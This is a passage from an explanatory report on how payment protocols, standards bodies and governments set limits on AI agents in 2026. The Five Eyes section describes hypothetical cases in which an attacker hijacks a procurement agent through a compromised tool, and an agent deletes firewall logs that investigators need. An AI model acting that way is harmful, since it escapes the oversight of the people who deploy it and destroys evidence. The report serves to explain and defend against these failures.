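AP2's standard conditions can't express either reading exactly. The open checkout mandate lists items and quantities but no prices. The payment mandate can cap one payment or the sum of several, but not the price of a single item. The agent therefore has to convert "$150 each" into a total or use a new kind of condition.

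| Condition | The $330 order | What else the condition allows |
|---|---|---|
| At most $300 in total | Refused | One ticket at $120 and one at $180, including fees |
| At most $350 in total | Allowed | Two tickets at $170 with $5 fees |
| At most $150 per ticket, before fees (new) | Allowed | Fees of any size |
| At most $150 per ticket, including fees (new) | Refused | No ticket that costs more than $150 altogether |

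Anyone can add a condition to AP2 by giving it a unique name, a set of fields and a rule for checking it. But software that doesn't recognise the condition must treat it as failed, so a user who adds one to state a limit precisely may find few sellers that can accept it. Like the format in the ten-firm game, a way of writing a limit becomes more useful as more companies adopt it.

The result can also depend on how the seller lists its fees. AP2's item check fails if an order contains anything the user didn't list, so a seller that enters the booking fees as separate items would fail, while one that adds them to the total would pass, even though both charge $330. The check also relies on product codes, which may not exist before tickets go on sale. A seller that is unsure what the user wants can require the user to come back and confirm.

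To settle the fee question, the mandate has to state the currency, whether the limit applies to each ticket or to the whole order, and whether it includes booking fees, taxes and delivery. If the limit excludes fees, the mandate should cap them separately. The simplest solution is probably for the trusted surface to display "two tickets, no more than $300 in total, including all fees". A user willing to pay $330 can then raise the limit before going to bed.

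AP2 doesn't decide who pays if the purchase goes through at $330 and the user disputes it, but the mandates help show what went wrong. If the user signed a limit of $300, the credential provider should have refused to release the token. The user has a strong case, and the loss should fall on a company that failed to check. If the agent turned "$150 each" into a limit of $350 and the user signed it, the merchant and the credential provider followed the signed limit. The user would have to complain to the agent's developer or accept the loss for not reading the screen. It is unclear whether a successful complaint should recover the whole $330 or only the $30 above the intended limit, especially if the user keeps the tickets.

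### How card networks could assign the loss

Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard can answer these questions by contract. The banks that issue their cards and the banks that collect payments for merchants agree to rules on who pays for a disputed charge. The networks have used such rules to spread a technical standard before. In October 2015, the main American networks moved the cost of most counterfeit-card fraud in shops to whichever side of the transaction hadn't adopted chip technology. Shops could keep swiping cards, but they risked paying for fraud that issuers had usually covered.

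A rule for agents could work the same way. The issuer might bear the loss if the merchant had checked a valid mandate, and the merchant if it hadn't checked. Each merchant would then gain from checking mandates whether or not its competitors did, like the firms with cheaper insurance in the ten-firm game. A network could also refuse purchases above $500 when the user is absent. This would set a shared limit, like Europe's €50 limit for contactless payments, but wouldn't require legislation.

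In April 2026 American Express promised that "in the future" it would protect eligible customers from charges caused by an agent's error, but the protection has not taken effect. ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) gives the conditions. The customer must have authorised a registered agent, the agent must have sent American Express the customer's authenticated instructions, and the customer must first try to return the purchase where possible. Claims may fail if the instructions were subjective, as with "best" or "really nice". The company has yet to publish the full terms.

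In October the company published Intent Intelligence, a framework for collecting those instructions. According to The Paypers' *American Express publishes Intent Intelligence framework*, software records limits such as the merchant and the maximum budget, and the customer approves them. The system then creates an identifier and a token, which the agent can exchange for a payment credential restricted to the approved purchase. The issuer learns about the limits before the agent buys anything. American Express had no live integrations when it published the framework.

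Under the April promise, an agent that spends $330 when the approved limit is $300 has clearly made an error. It is less clear whether the promise would help a customer who approved $350 without noticing that the agent had misunderstood. The purchase would match the authenticated instructions, but those instructions would contain the mistake.

American Express can make such a promise more easily than its competitors because it both issues cards and runs its network. Visa and Mastercard would have to divide the losses among many banks with different interests. Mastercard offers Verifiable Intent as evidence for disputes, but better evidence doesn't by itself change which company bears a loss. Networks also earn more when people buy more, so they have more reason to reassure customers about agents than to cap what agents spend.

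### The move to FIDO and EMVCo's running total

Google and Mastercard contributed both specifications to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association known for passkeys, which replace passwords. The FIDO Alliance (2026) announced this on 28 April and assigned the work to two groups. Members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair the group on agent authentication, with vice-chairs from Amazon, Google and Okta. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the payments group, which is developing the specifications for agents' purchases. Some of these companies are direct competitors, which should make it harder for any one company to steer the result. But all the chairs and vice-chairs come from companies, and none represents consumers.

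Anthropic employees kept the final say over MCP after its donation to the Agentic AI Foundation. FIDO is treating AP2 and Verifiable Intent as first drafts, which its members will review and may change. The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* notes that Google released version 0.2, still a pre-release version, along with the donation. That version added purchases made while the user is absent, so the part of AP2 that delegates the most authority is also among the newest.

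FIDO has made modest progress since April. Its *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes both groups as still developing their documents. Agents were the topic for much of the last day of FIDO's 2026 conference. FIDO also certifies products, so it could eventually test whether payment software rejects an order above the limit.

American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard, UnionPay and Visa jointly own EMVCo, which manages the specifications behind chip cards. EMVCo announced its work on agents in November 2025 and released a draft framework on 1 September 2026, with comments due by the end of that month (EMVCo, 2026).

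The draft deals with permissions that last for several purchases. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of an agent that may spend $300 a month on groceries. After orders of $70, $90 and $100, it has $40 left, so a fourth order for $60 would exceed the limit, even though the card would still be valid and the merchant would have done nothing wrong. The signed permission shows the $300 limit but not the $260 already spent.

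AP2 has a budget condition for such cases, but the company that checks it must keep the running total and might see only the payments it handles. EMVCo proposes "Intent Services", in which authorised companies could register a permission, look it up and update it after each purchase. That would prevent several merchants from each assuming the whole $300 was available. It would also create another record of people's shopping plans, and someone would have to decide whether payments stop when the service is down.

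Nobody has to adopt EMVCo's draft, but EMVCo's specifications already support much of the world's card infrastructure. EMVCo presents Intent Services as a complement to Verifiable Intent and works with FIDO. It may later add ways to identify agents and mark the payments they make.

### Which systems compete

OpenAI and the payments company Stripe announced their Agentic Commerce Protocol on 29 September 2025, thirteen days after AP2. According to Agentic Payment Research's *Protocol Deep Dive*, the OpenAI and Stripe design connected an AI assistant directly to a merchant's checkout and to Stripe's payment system, while AP2 added signed permissions to other systems. The checkout protocol more closely related to AP2 is the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which handles the order itself and is compatible with AP2.

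| System | Main function | Closest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Records what the user allowed | Verifiable Intent, Intent Intelligence |
| Verifiable Intent | Ties that record to the card issuer's credential | AP2, Intent Intelligence |
| Intent Intelligence (American Express) | Gives the issuer the user's limits before the purchase | AP2, Verifiable Intent |
| Intent Services (EMVCo draft) | Tracks how much of a permission remains | AP2's budget condition |
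| Universal Commerce Protocol | Assembles and completes an order | Agentic Commerce Protocol |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol (OpenAI and Stripe) | Completes an order from inside an AI assistant | Universal Commerce Protocol |
| Visa Intelligent Commerce | Helps merchants and banks recognise and process agents' card payments | Mastercard Agent Pay |
| x402 | Moves money between programs over the internet | Card payments |

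Systems that do the same job compete most directly. A merchant has little reason to want two ways for an assistant to place an order, and an issuer has little reason to want three records of what a cardholder approved. But AP2 can work alongside x402, because AP2 records the permission and x402 moves the money. Mastercard also plans to build Verifiable Intent into Agent Pay, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google*.

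### Will the protocols fit together?

PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) warns merchants against waiting for one protocol to win, because probably none will. The companies have commercial reasons to keep their systems separate. Google and OpenAI each want purchases to begin in their own assistant, and each card network has its own agent programme. Katz and Shapiro's model predicts that firms with large networks will be reluctant to make their systems compatible with others.

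Optional features can divide the market further. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* explains that the AP2 extension works only if the merchant and the shopping platform both declare support. A merchant and a platform can therefore both use UCP and still have no signed mandate for a purchase.

Good evidence also suggests that the systems will connect. Google helped write both AP2 and Verifiable Intent, and OpenAI co-chairs a FIDO group despite having a rival commerce protocol. *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026) reports that the three companies were working in September 2026 to make their protocols compatible. Payment processors can also translate between protocols. Stripe, Adyen and PayPal already serve many merchants, and AP2 lets a merchant hand its mandate checks to a processor. A small shop might then accept several protocols without knowing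 which one an agent had used.

The card networks will probably agree on the basic data fields, since they jointly own EMVCo and serve many of the same merchants. The assistants' checkout systems are more likely to stay separate. Translating between protocols can lose part of a user's spending limit. If one system records "at most $150 per ticket, before fees" and another accepts only a total, the processor has to pick a number, which may change the limit without the user seeing it.

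### Partners, tests and purchases

Most of the published figures are counts of companies. The sixty partners at AP2's launch had announced support, but that doesn't show that any of them processed a payment with it. AP2's sample programs simulate the payment companies, so a developer can try the protocol without moving any money.

Visa has gone further with Agentic Ready, a programme in which companies test purchases by agents. In November, Visa opened it to merchants and payment processors, with more than 140 participants joining over 175 card issuers in 45 markets (Visa, 2026). The issuers test with their own cards, which is better evidence than a supportive quotation in a press release, but a bank that has tested one purchase counts as much in these totals as one that has processed thousands.

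The Paypers' *Visa extends Agentic Ready to acceptance* reports that the payment processor Worldline completed live transactions by agents in several European markets in the summer of 2026. These transactions show that existing card systems can process payments made by agents, but not how often customers want agents to pay for them. In a survey cited in PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), 56% of consumers said they would let an agent search for and compare products, and 37% said they would let it authorise payments.

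Visa's pilot with Billtrust, a business payments company, comes closest to the accounts-payable agent. In the pilot, agents paid real invoices through suppliers' websites from start to finish. The invoices had already been approved, so the agents did not decide whether to pay them.

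## 2026: Governments and standards bodies take up AI agents

In 2026 governments and standards bodies began to publish rules for AI agents that do work such as editing contracts, sorting job applications or updating servers. Payment networks can refuse an agent's purchase, but no network monitors these other actions. Almost all of the rules are voluntary, and companies supplied much of their content. The rules list the decisions an organisation should make about an agent's authority but, with a few exceptions, leave those decisions to the organisation. The European Union's AI Act binds companies, but its main duties on human oversight don't apply until December 2027.

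### Singapore's framework

On 22 January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched the first government framework written specifically for AI agents. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore Governance Framework for Agentic AI Launched* (2026) describes its four parts: organisations should assess and limit risks before deploying an agent, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place, and help users act responsibly. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* adds that people who only interact with an agent, such as customers, should know its limits and be able to reach a person. Employees who use an agent in their work mainly need training.

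None of these measures is compulsory, and the government's launch statement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), presents them as recommendations. But Kroehl writes in *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) that the framework "requires" each agent to have a verifiable digital identity and a record of who authorised its actions. Kroehl's company builds identity technology for agents, so it benefits if customers read a recommendation as a requirement. A buyer who reads it that way may copy it into a contract, which would make it binding.

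IMDA released version 1.5 on 20 May after consulting more than 60 organisations, according to Global Biz Outlook's *Singapore Strengthens AI Governance with New Agentic AI Framework Update*. The new version includes case studies from organisations that have applied the framework. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA Updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) lists multi-agent systems, agents from third parties, and automation bias (trusting a machine's output too readily) among the topics. IMDA acknowledges contributors, which gives companies a reason to share their methods. Few are likely to send in a case where an agent went badly wrong, so the examples may make current practice look better than it is.

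### NIST's work on identity

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project that month on how to identify agents and control their access. The problem, according to Kroehl, is that companies commonly run agents through generic service accounts, which are logins meant for programs. If five agents share one account, its records may show that an invoice was paid but not which agent paid it. The company also can't lock out one agent without locking out the other four.

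Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* explains that NIST would build a demonstration from commercially available products and turn it into a practical guide. Some respondents sent in whole designs. Project Navi, for example, proposed dividing a coding agent's work among three isolated programs so that the agent never holds the powerful credentials. The agent requests temporary permissions from a broker, which asks a person where necessary, and a third program carries out the privileged actions.

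Anthropic welcomed the project but worried about how others might use the results. If an agent identifies itself to a website, the owner can decide how to treat it, but the company that carries the site's traffic can also block the agent or charge it a fee. Anthropic argued that such blocks and fees would put developers who label their agents honestly at a disadvantage to those who disguise them. Anthropic would pay those fees itself because its agents browse the web, but any developer would have an incentive to hide its agents.

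Galluzzo reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026) that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST summarizes them on its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* page and accepts further comments there on a rolling basis. In August, Fisher argued in *Back to the Future* (2026) for getting identity right first, and NIST noted that many of the problems had troubled identity systems for decades. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) followed in October. On 10 November, NIST was still presenting its next steps at an identity conference.

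A NIST guide wouldn't bind anyone by itself, but buyers could require it in their contracts. The Defense Department already does this with SP 800-171, NIST's rules on protecting sensitive government information, so many American defence contractors have to follow them.

### The Five Eyes advisory

The most detailed official advice came from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026) covers the design, development, deployment and operation of agents. CISA (2026) lists six agencies as its authors, including two American ones, CISA and the NSA. The NSA (2026) announced it on 30 April as a "Cybersecurity Information Sheet", a form of guidance with no legal force.

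One of its hypothetical cases resembles the accounts-payable agent. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance system, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only when it installs the agent. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments through the agent. No alarm goes off, because the activity looks like a trusted agent's usual work in the records.

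To prevent this, the agencies want each agent to have its own cryptographic identity and an entry in a registry, and they want systems to refuse any agent that isn't listed. A central service should check the agent's authority at every request. Agents may not change their own privileges, and may delegate only if each grant is recorded and has an expiry time.

The agencies say that the people who design or operate a system should decide which actions need approval, and they explicitly rule out leaving that choice to the agent. Their examples of actions that need approval are system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records. This position is stricter than Anthropic's approach, which relies partly on Claude to notice when it should ask. The agencies also suggest requiring several agents to agree on actions with moderate stakes, and adding a person's approval when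 the stakes are high. Agreement among agents is weak protection if they all run on the same model.

In another case the agencies describe, an employee without special privileges tells an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent has permission to do both, so it deletes the evidence an investigator would need. The agencies therefore recommend keeping agents in environments where they can't write to the logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

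| | Singapore's framework | NIST's identity project | Five Eyes advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary guidance | A proposal; the planned guide would be voluntary | Voluntary guidance |
| Identity | An identity for each agent that others can verify | Asks how to identify and authenticate agents | A separate cryptographic identity and a registry |
| Scope | Limit the risks before deployment | Asks how to authorise agents | The least access the task needs, checked at every request |
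| Escalation | A person whom users can reach | Still open; respondents have proposed approval steps | A person approves high-impact actions, which people choose in advance |
| Records | Which agent acted, and on whose authority | Asks how to audit agents and prove who acted | Full logs that agents can't alter |
| Status in late 2026 | Version 1.5, since May | Comments summarised, two articles published | Published in spring 2026 |

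The agencies also recommend that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which is the closest any of the three texts comes to a shared limit. But each organisation has to judge for itself what counts as low risk, by considering an action's impact, likelihood and reversibility. The accounts-payable agent's matching work would probably qualify as low risk, but its payments might not. The agencies note in their introduction that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, so many organisations had passed the limit before the advice appeared.

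### China, ISO, IEC and IEEE

China's national standard for connecting agents deals with much the same problem as MCP and A2A. Chinese law reserves mandatory national standards for matters such as health, safety and national security. Most other national standards are recommendations, although a regulator or a state-owned buyer can require them. The choice of subject weakly supports the hypothesis, because China's government has ample power to impose limits but still agreed on a connection standard. It may also set limits by other means.

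The international bodies have mostly worked on management, vocabulary and interfaces. ISO and IEC share a committee on AI, which produced ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023. It describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems, including how to assign responsibility and assess risks. An auditor can certify the organisation against the standard. Like ISO 9000, it lets each organisation set its own limits.

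The same committee's technical specification on controllability, ISO/IEC TS 8200, is closer to delegation because it covers how control passes between an automated system and a person. The committee also has a project on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105. At IEEE, the P3394 project concerns a common interface for agents built on language models. None of these serves a purpose comparable to that of the €50 limit on contactless payments.

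### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar. Other articles require high-risk systems to log events automatically, and generally require companies to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

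The Act has no separate category for agents, so an agent's classification depends on the job it does. An agent that screens job applicants or judges whether a person can repay a loan would normally be high-risk, while one that pays a company's suppliers normally wouldn't. Article 14 would therefore apply in full to an agent that only ranks CVs, but not to the accounts-payable agent, even when it moves $5,000.

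In one case, Article 14 sets a firm limit on what people may let a machine decide. Nobody may act on a match from certain remote biometric systems, such as facial recognition in a public place, until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law may waive this rule for police and border authorities where applying it would be disproportionate. Europe's legislators otherwise applied the two-person minimum to every developer and user of such systems.

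For everything else, the Commission has asked Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to define "effectively" more precisely. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, a developer who follows that standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. A regulator can still challenge the developer, but has to show what is wrong. The standard is voluntary, but proving compliance another way usually takes more work and carries more risk, so companies have a strong reason to follow it.

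The draft most relevant to Article 14, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. The standards bodies missed their original 2025 deadline, so companies faced legal duties without the standards meant to explain them. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and member states agreed on new dates. The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law.

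### A standard form for delegation

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) includes a form for recording an agent's authority, called an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP). The Forum wrote the report with the consultancy Capgemini, drawing on workshops and interviews with companies. Each profile covers one agent system in one workflow, so a company that uses the same agent for invoices and travel expenses fills in two. The last column below shows how the accounts-payable agent's profile might look.

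| Section | What it records | When it is complete | Example entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | The agent's purpose, what it may not do, when it escalates, and its owner | The company has formally approved all four | Matches invoices and pays known suppliers; the head of accounts payable owns it |
| B. Operating context | Workflow, users, systems, types of data and countries | The owner has accepted the description | The accounting system and one bank account; suppliers in France and Germany |
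| C. Authority and consequential events | Each action as permitted, conditional or prohibited, with a checkpoint and approver for anything consequential | Every consequential event has both | Payments up to $5,000 permitted; larger ones need a named employee; adding suppliers prohibited |
| D. Controls and enforcement | The technical control behind each limit, and ways to pause or stop the agent | The controls work in the live system and nobody can bypass them in normal operation | The payment system rejects transfers above $5,000 |
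| E. Evaluation evidence and promotion gates | Risk tier, tests, pass marks, and the evidence needed before the agent gets more authority | The agent has passed the tests for its tier | 2,000 old invoices, including bills that someone has split to get under the cap |
| F. Monitoring, incidents and change log | What the agent does in use, what goes wrong, and every material change | Staff can reconstruct a consequential event from start to finish | An alert when one supplier sends several bills just under $5,000 |
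| G. Sign-offs and re-authorisation | Who approved the agent, when they will review it, and what triggers an earlier review | The deployment owner and the risk owner have signed | Review every six months, and whenever the cap changes |

The company completes sections A to C and designs D and E before building anything. It then installs the controls, runs the tests and collects signatures. Once the agent is live, the monitoring in F can lead the company to revise the earlier sections. D's requirement that no critical limit depend solely on another AI's oversight is especially useful. The $5,000 cap would violate this requirement if only a second model enforced it.

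When one agent calls another, the Forum uses the intersection of their permissions. Suppose the first agent may pay known suppliers up to $5,000, and the second agent's profile allows it to pay suppliers in Germany up to $8,000. When the first calls the second, the second may pay only known German suppliers, up to $5,000. The Forum has no comparable rule for a buyer's agent and a seller's agent whose companies have given them conflicting limits, which it describes as an emerging problem.

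To address the weaknesses of human approval, the Forum also suggests rotating the people who approve actions and testing them on cases with known answers. A finance department could add a few false invoices to the queue each month and count how many the reviewer catches. That would measure the reviewer's attention much better than a log of approvals would.

The profile standardises the questions and leaves the limits blank, as the IEEE standard for automated driving did. A blank with a name beside it is harder to overlook than a setting hidden in software, and an auditor can compare the figure on the form with what the payment system accepts. The Forum suggests that parts of the profile could serve as evidence of human oversight under Article 14. The profile is voluntary, and the Forum calls it an early contribution towards a standard.

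### Authority that grows without a decision

The sections on promotion and re-authorisation address a problem that Saxena, in *Agentic AI Governance Lessons from Financial Services*, reports from conversations with banks and payment networks. Their payment agents began by flagging anomalies and waiting for a person to act. When the agents proved reliable, staff relaxed the confirmation requirements, then raised the thresholds and connected new systems. Each change was reasonable, but together they turned a cautious pilot into a high-risk system that the company still supervised as a pilot. According to Saxena, no one had decided to make that overall change.

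The $5,000 cap could loosen similarly. If a manager raises it by 30% every three months, each time for a sensible reason, it reaches about $24,000 after a year and a half (5,000 × 1.3⁶). A bank's trading limits can loosen even less noticeably, as value-at-risk (VaR) limits do when markets are calm.

Saxena's account is plausible but weak evidence. Saxena doesn't name a bank or say how many cases there were, and the account introduces a risk-classification tool from the Responsible AI Institute, where Saxena works. Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, call this growth of authority one of the dominant failures in practice, but they cite Saxena for it, so their paper isn't independent evidence. The Five Eyes agencies describe a different problem, in which permissions are too broad from the start.

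The institute's tool, TrustX, rates an agent as low, medium or high risk on twelve dimensions, and calls for a new rating when the agent's authority, tools or access to data "materially changes". Under that wording, the company could decide that a 30% increase is never material if it compares each new cap with the previous one. It should instead compare the new cap with the last one that somebody reviewed in full. If a cap more than 50% above that figure triggered a fresh review, the second increase, to $8,450, would require one.

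Small steps may also be the right way to extend authority. The Five Eyes agencies recommend starting with little autonomy and adding more as evidence accumulates, and the Forum's promotion gates work the same way. But somebody has to examine the evidence and sign off. Saxena found that this is hard to arrange when the product team owns the model, engineers own the infrastructure and compliance staff own the policy, because each can blame the others after a bad decision.

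In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators issued new guidance on managing the risks of models. According to Joshi and colleagues, a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI, but the agencies still hold each bank responsible for governing whatever the guidance leaves out.

### Certificates and insurance

The best-known certificate written for agents is AIUC-1, from a consortium around the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also arranges insurance. Its six groups of controls cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society, according to Joshi and colleagues. Holders include ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, and UiPath, which sells office automation software. ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are more common among large AI companies, and Anthropic has held one since January 2025. They cover how an organisation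 manages AI and don't show that a particular agent stays within its authority.

AIUC-1 comes closer to that, but its control against unauthorised actions depends on what the company has authorised, so an agent with a $50,000 cap could pass as easily as one with a $500 cap. Auditors of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme faced the same difficulty.

Insurers could do more than auditors, since they can charge extra for a high cap, as the insurer does in the ten-firm game. The start-up behind AIUC-1 is trying to link its certificate to insurance, and ElevenLabs obtained insurance for its agents based on its certificate. An insurer has good reason to want strict tests because it pays for an agent's mistakes, while a certifier has some reason to pass the customers who pay its fees.

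Insurers don't generally require a certificate, and some have tried to avoid insuring AI. Since January 2026, Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, has offered them optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. Specialist firms do sell cover for AI. One of them, the Canadian firm Armilla, assesses the customer's AI itself and offers policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. A company that loses its ordinary cover for AI may have to accept an outside assessment to get it back, which would spread testing faster than a voluntary certificate can.

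### Would rules freeze designs too early?

Anthropic made the main case against detailed product rules in its March letter to NIST. It sells chat assistants, browsing agents, coding agents and systems in which several agents work in parallel, and each needs different controls. Requiring approval for every action, for example, suits a short task much better than a session with hundreds of actions. Anthropic therefore wants NIST's work on models to focus on definitions, measurement and evaluation. If NIST does write product standards, Anthropic says the agency should have a clear theory of what they add and enough resources to keep up.

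The letter also contains a good reply to this. Anthropic divides an agent into the model, its tools, the harness (the software that runs the model step by step and passes on its requests) and the environment it runs in. Anthropic argues that when something tricks the model, the harness and the environment determine how much damage follows. Standards that covered only the model would miss the parts that Anthropic itself considers decisive. The tests under realistic conditions that Anthropic requests would cover some of those parts, but they wouldn't oblige anyone to fix the problems they revealed.

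A rule can also require a result without specifying the design. "No payment above the cap without a person's approval" works with a prompt, an approved plan or a bank that holds the transfer until someone confirms it. A rule that specified the prompt would become outdated much sooner. JPMorgan Chase asked for roughly this approach in comments to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The company wanted descriptions of good practice that were concrete enough to use but not overly prescriptive about technical details.

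Designs can also freeze without a rule. Some early MCP servers, for example, stayed in use without requiring a login. Anthropic's objection is strongest for permissions between agents, where companies are still trying very different architectures. It is weak for giving each agent its own identity, because companies have decades of experience with what goes wrong when users share a login.

### From a control objective to a working control

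Joshi and colleagues make nearly the opposite complaint, that official texts and certificates list what to control but don't explain how. Control B006 in AIUC-1, for example, is to "prevent unauthorized AI agent actions". A finance department can agree with that and still not know what its software should do when an agent asks to send $7,000.

The complaint is only partly fair to the Five Eyes agencies, which do recommend mechanisms, such as fresh cryptographic proof of identity before each privileged request. There is also a reason to leave mechanisms out, because guidance that named particular software would soon be out of date. But somebody has to turn the guidance into mechanisms, and Joshi and colleagues built a prototype called AgenticRei to show how.

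AgenticRei intercepts each action before it happens and reduces it to an actor, an operation and a target. A rule engine outside the language model checks these against the organisation's policy and permits or blocks the action. It blocks any action that no rule covers. In early measurements, a decision took less than 10 milliseconds.

The engine can also attach a duty to a permission, such as telling the head of security after installing software, and waive that duty in defined cases. One rule can take priority over another. In the payments example, an agent may not make a high-value payment unless it presents an approval from the treasury. Raising the threshold for high-value payments means changing the policy, and the log records which version of the policy applied to each decision. The gradual growth Saxena describes would therefore leave a trace, although someone would still have to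 read the log.

The prototype only simulates checking whether an approval is genuine. It can record a duty and track its deadline, but it can't make the agent carry out the duty. The company must also define "high-value" for itself.

The payments example shows how easily translation can introduce errors. As printed, the policy has no rule that permits ordinary payments, so the engine would block even a $50 invoice unless the treasury had approved it. The policy also attaches a currency transaction report to every approved payment. American banks file those reports for cash transactions above $10,000, and a payments agent doesn't handle cash. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that writing such policies takes expertise in both governance and logic, and that their policy language still lacks a way to check for conflicts before the rules go live.

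## 2026: Disputes and failures over limits set by one company

In 2026, a customer rejected precise limits that Anthropic had set, and a contractor's mistake made another useless. The US Defense Department shut Anthropic out of its systems after the company insisted on two limits on military use, while competitors accepted the department's terms. That summer, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google disclosed that their models had entered real organisations' systems during security tests. The companies and their testing contractor made their own fixes but have not adopted a common testing rule.

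### Two limits in a military contract

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

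These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude, so it might never have found out about a violation, and it had no technical means of blocking one.

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. At a meeting on 24 February he called Anthropic's concerns understandable but gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that endanger national security. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits, which would have meant treating the company as essential to national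 security.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth signed formal designations under two procurement laws on 3 March. The next morning his negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a new draft of the contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

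### What Directive 3000.09 requires

How much Anthropic's limit on weapons added depends on the rules the department already had. The main one is Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* dates to November 2012. A revision in January 2023 left its core unchanged, according to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023).

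The 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Designers of such weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. A commander who chooses the place, the time and the type of target before switching the weapon on may have exercised enough judgement, even if the weapon then picks out individual targets itself.

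Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons twice, before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews when the military need is urgent. Some systems are exempt, such as operator-supervised systems that defend ships against incoming missiles. The directive therefore resembles a review of an agent's design more than a rule that the agent must escalate particular decisions. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* adds that the directive has no specific testing protocols for AI.

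Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, observes that people still can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, despite a shared definition. This makes a contract that prohibits them harder to apply.

The department can change its directive alone, just as a company can change its own framework. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews. The military had already revised its targeting guidance in April. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the revised guidance anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them, and suggests that future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions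 and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. By December, the Pentagon had set deadlines for a new command that Hegseth had proposed two months earlier, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Anthropic's clause would have stayed the same while these rules changed.

### A supplier or an elected government?

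The government's best argument is accountability. Voters can remove a president who uses weapons badly, and Congress can restrict the military by law, but nobody elected Amodei. A supplier's limit can also create doubt during an operation. Michael told the court that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. An officer under missile attack can't wait for a vendor's approval. If twenty suppliers each had their own exclusions, commanders would also have to remember what each supplier's software was allowed to do.

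Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank allied with Trump, makes a careful version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier of critical software keeping control over lawful military uses.

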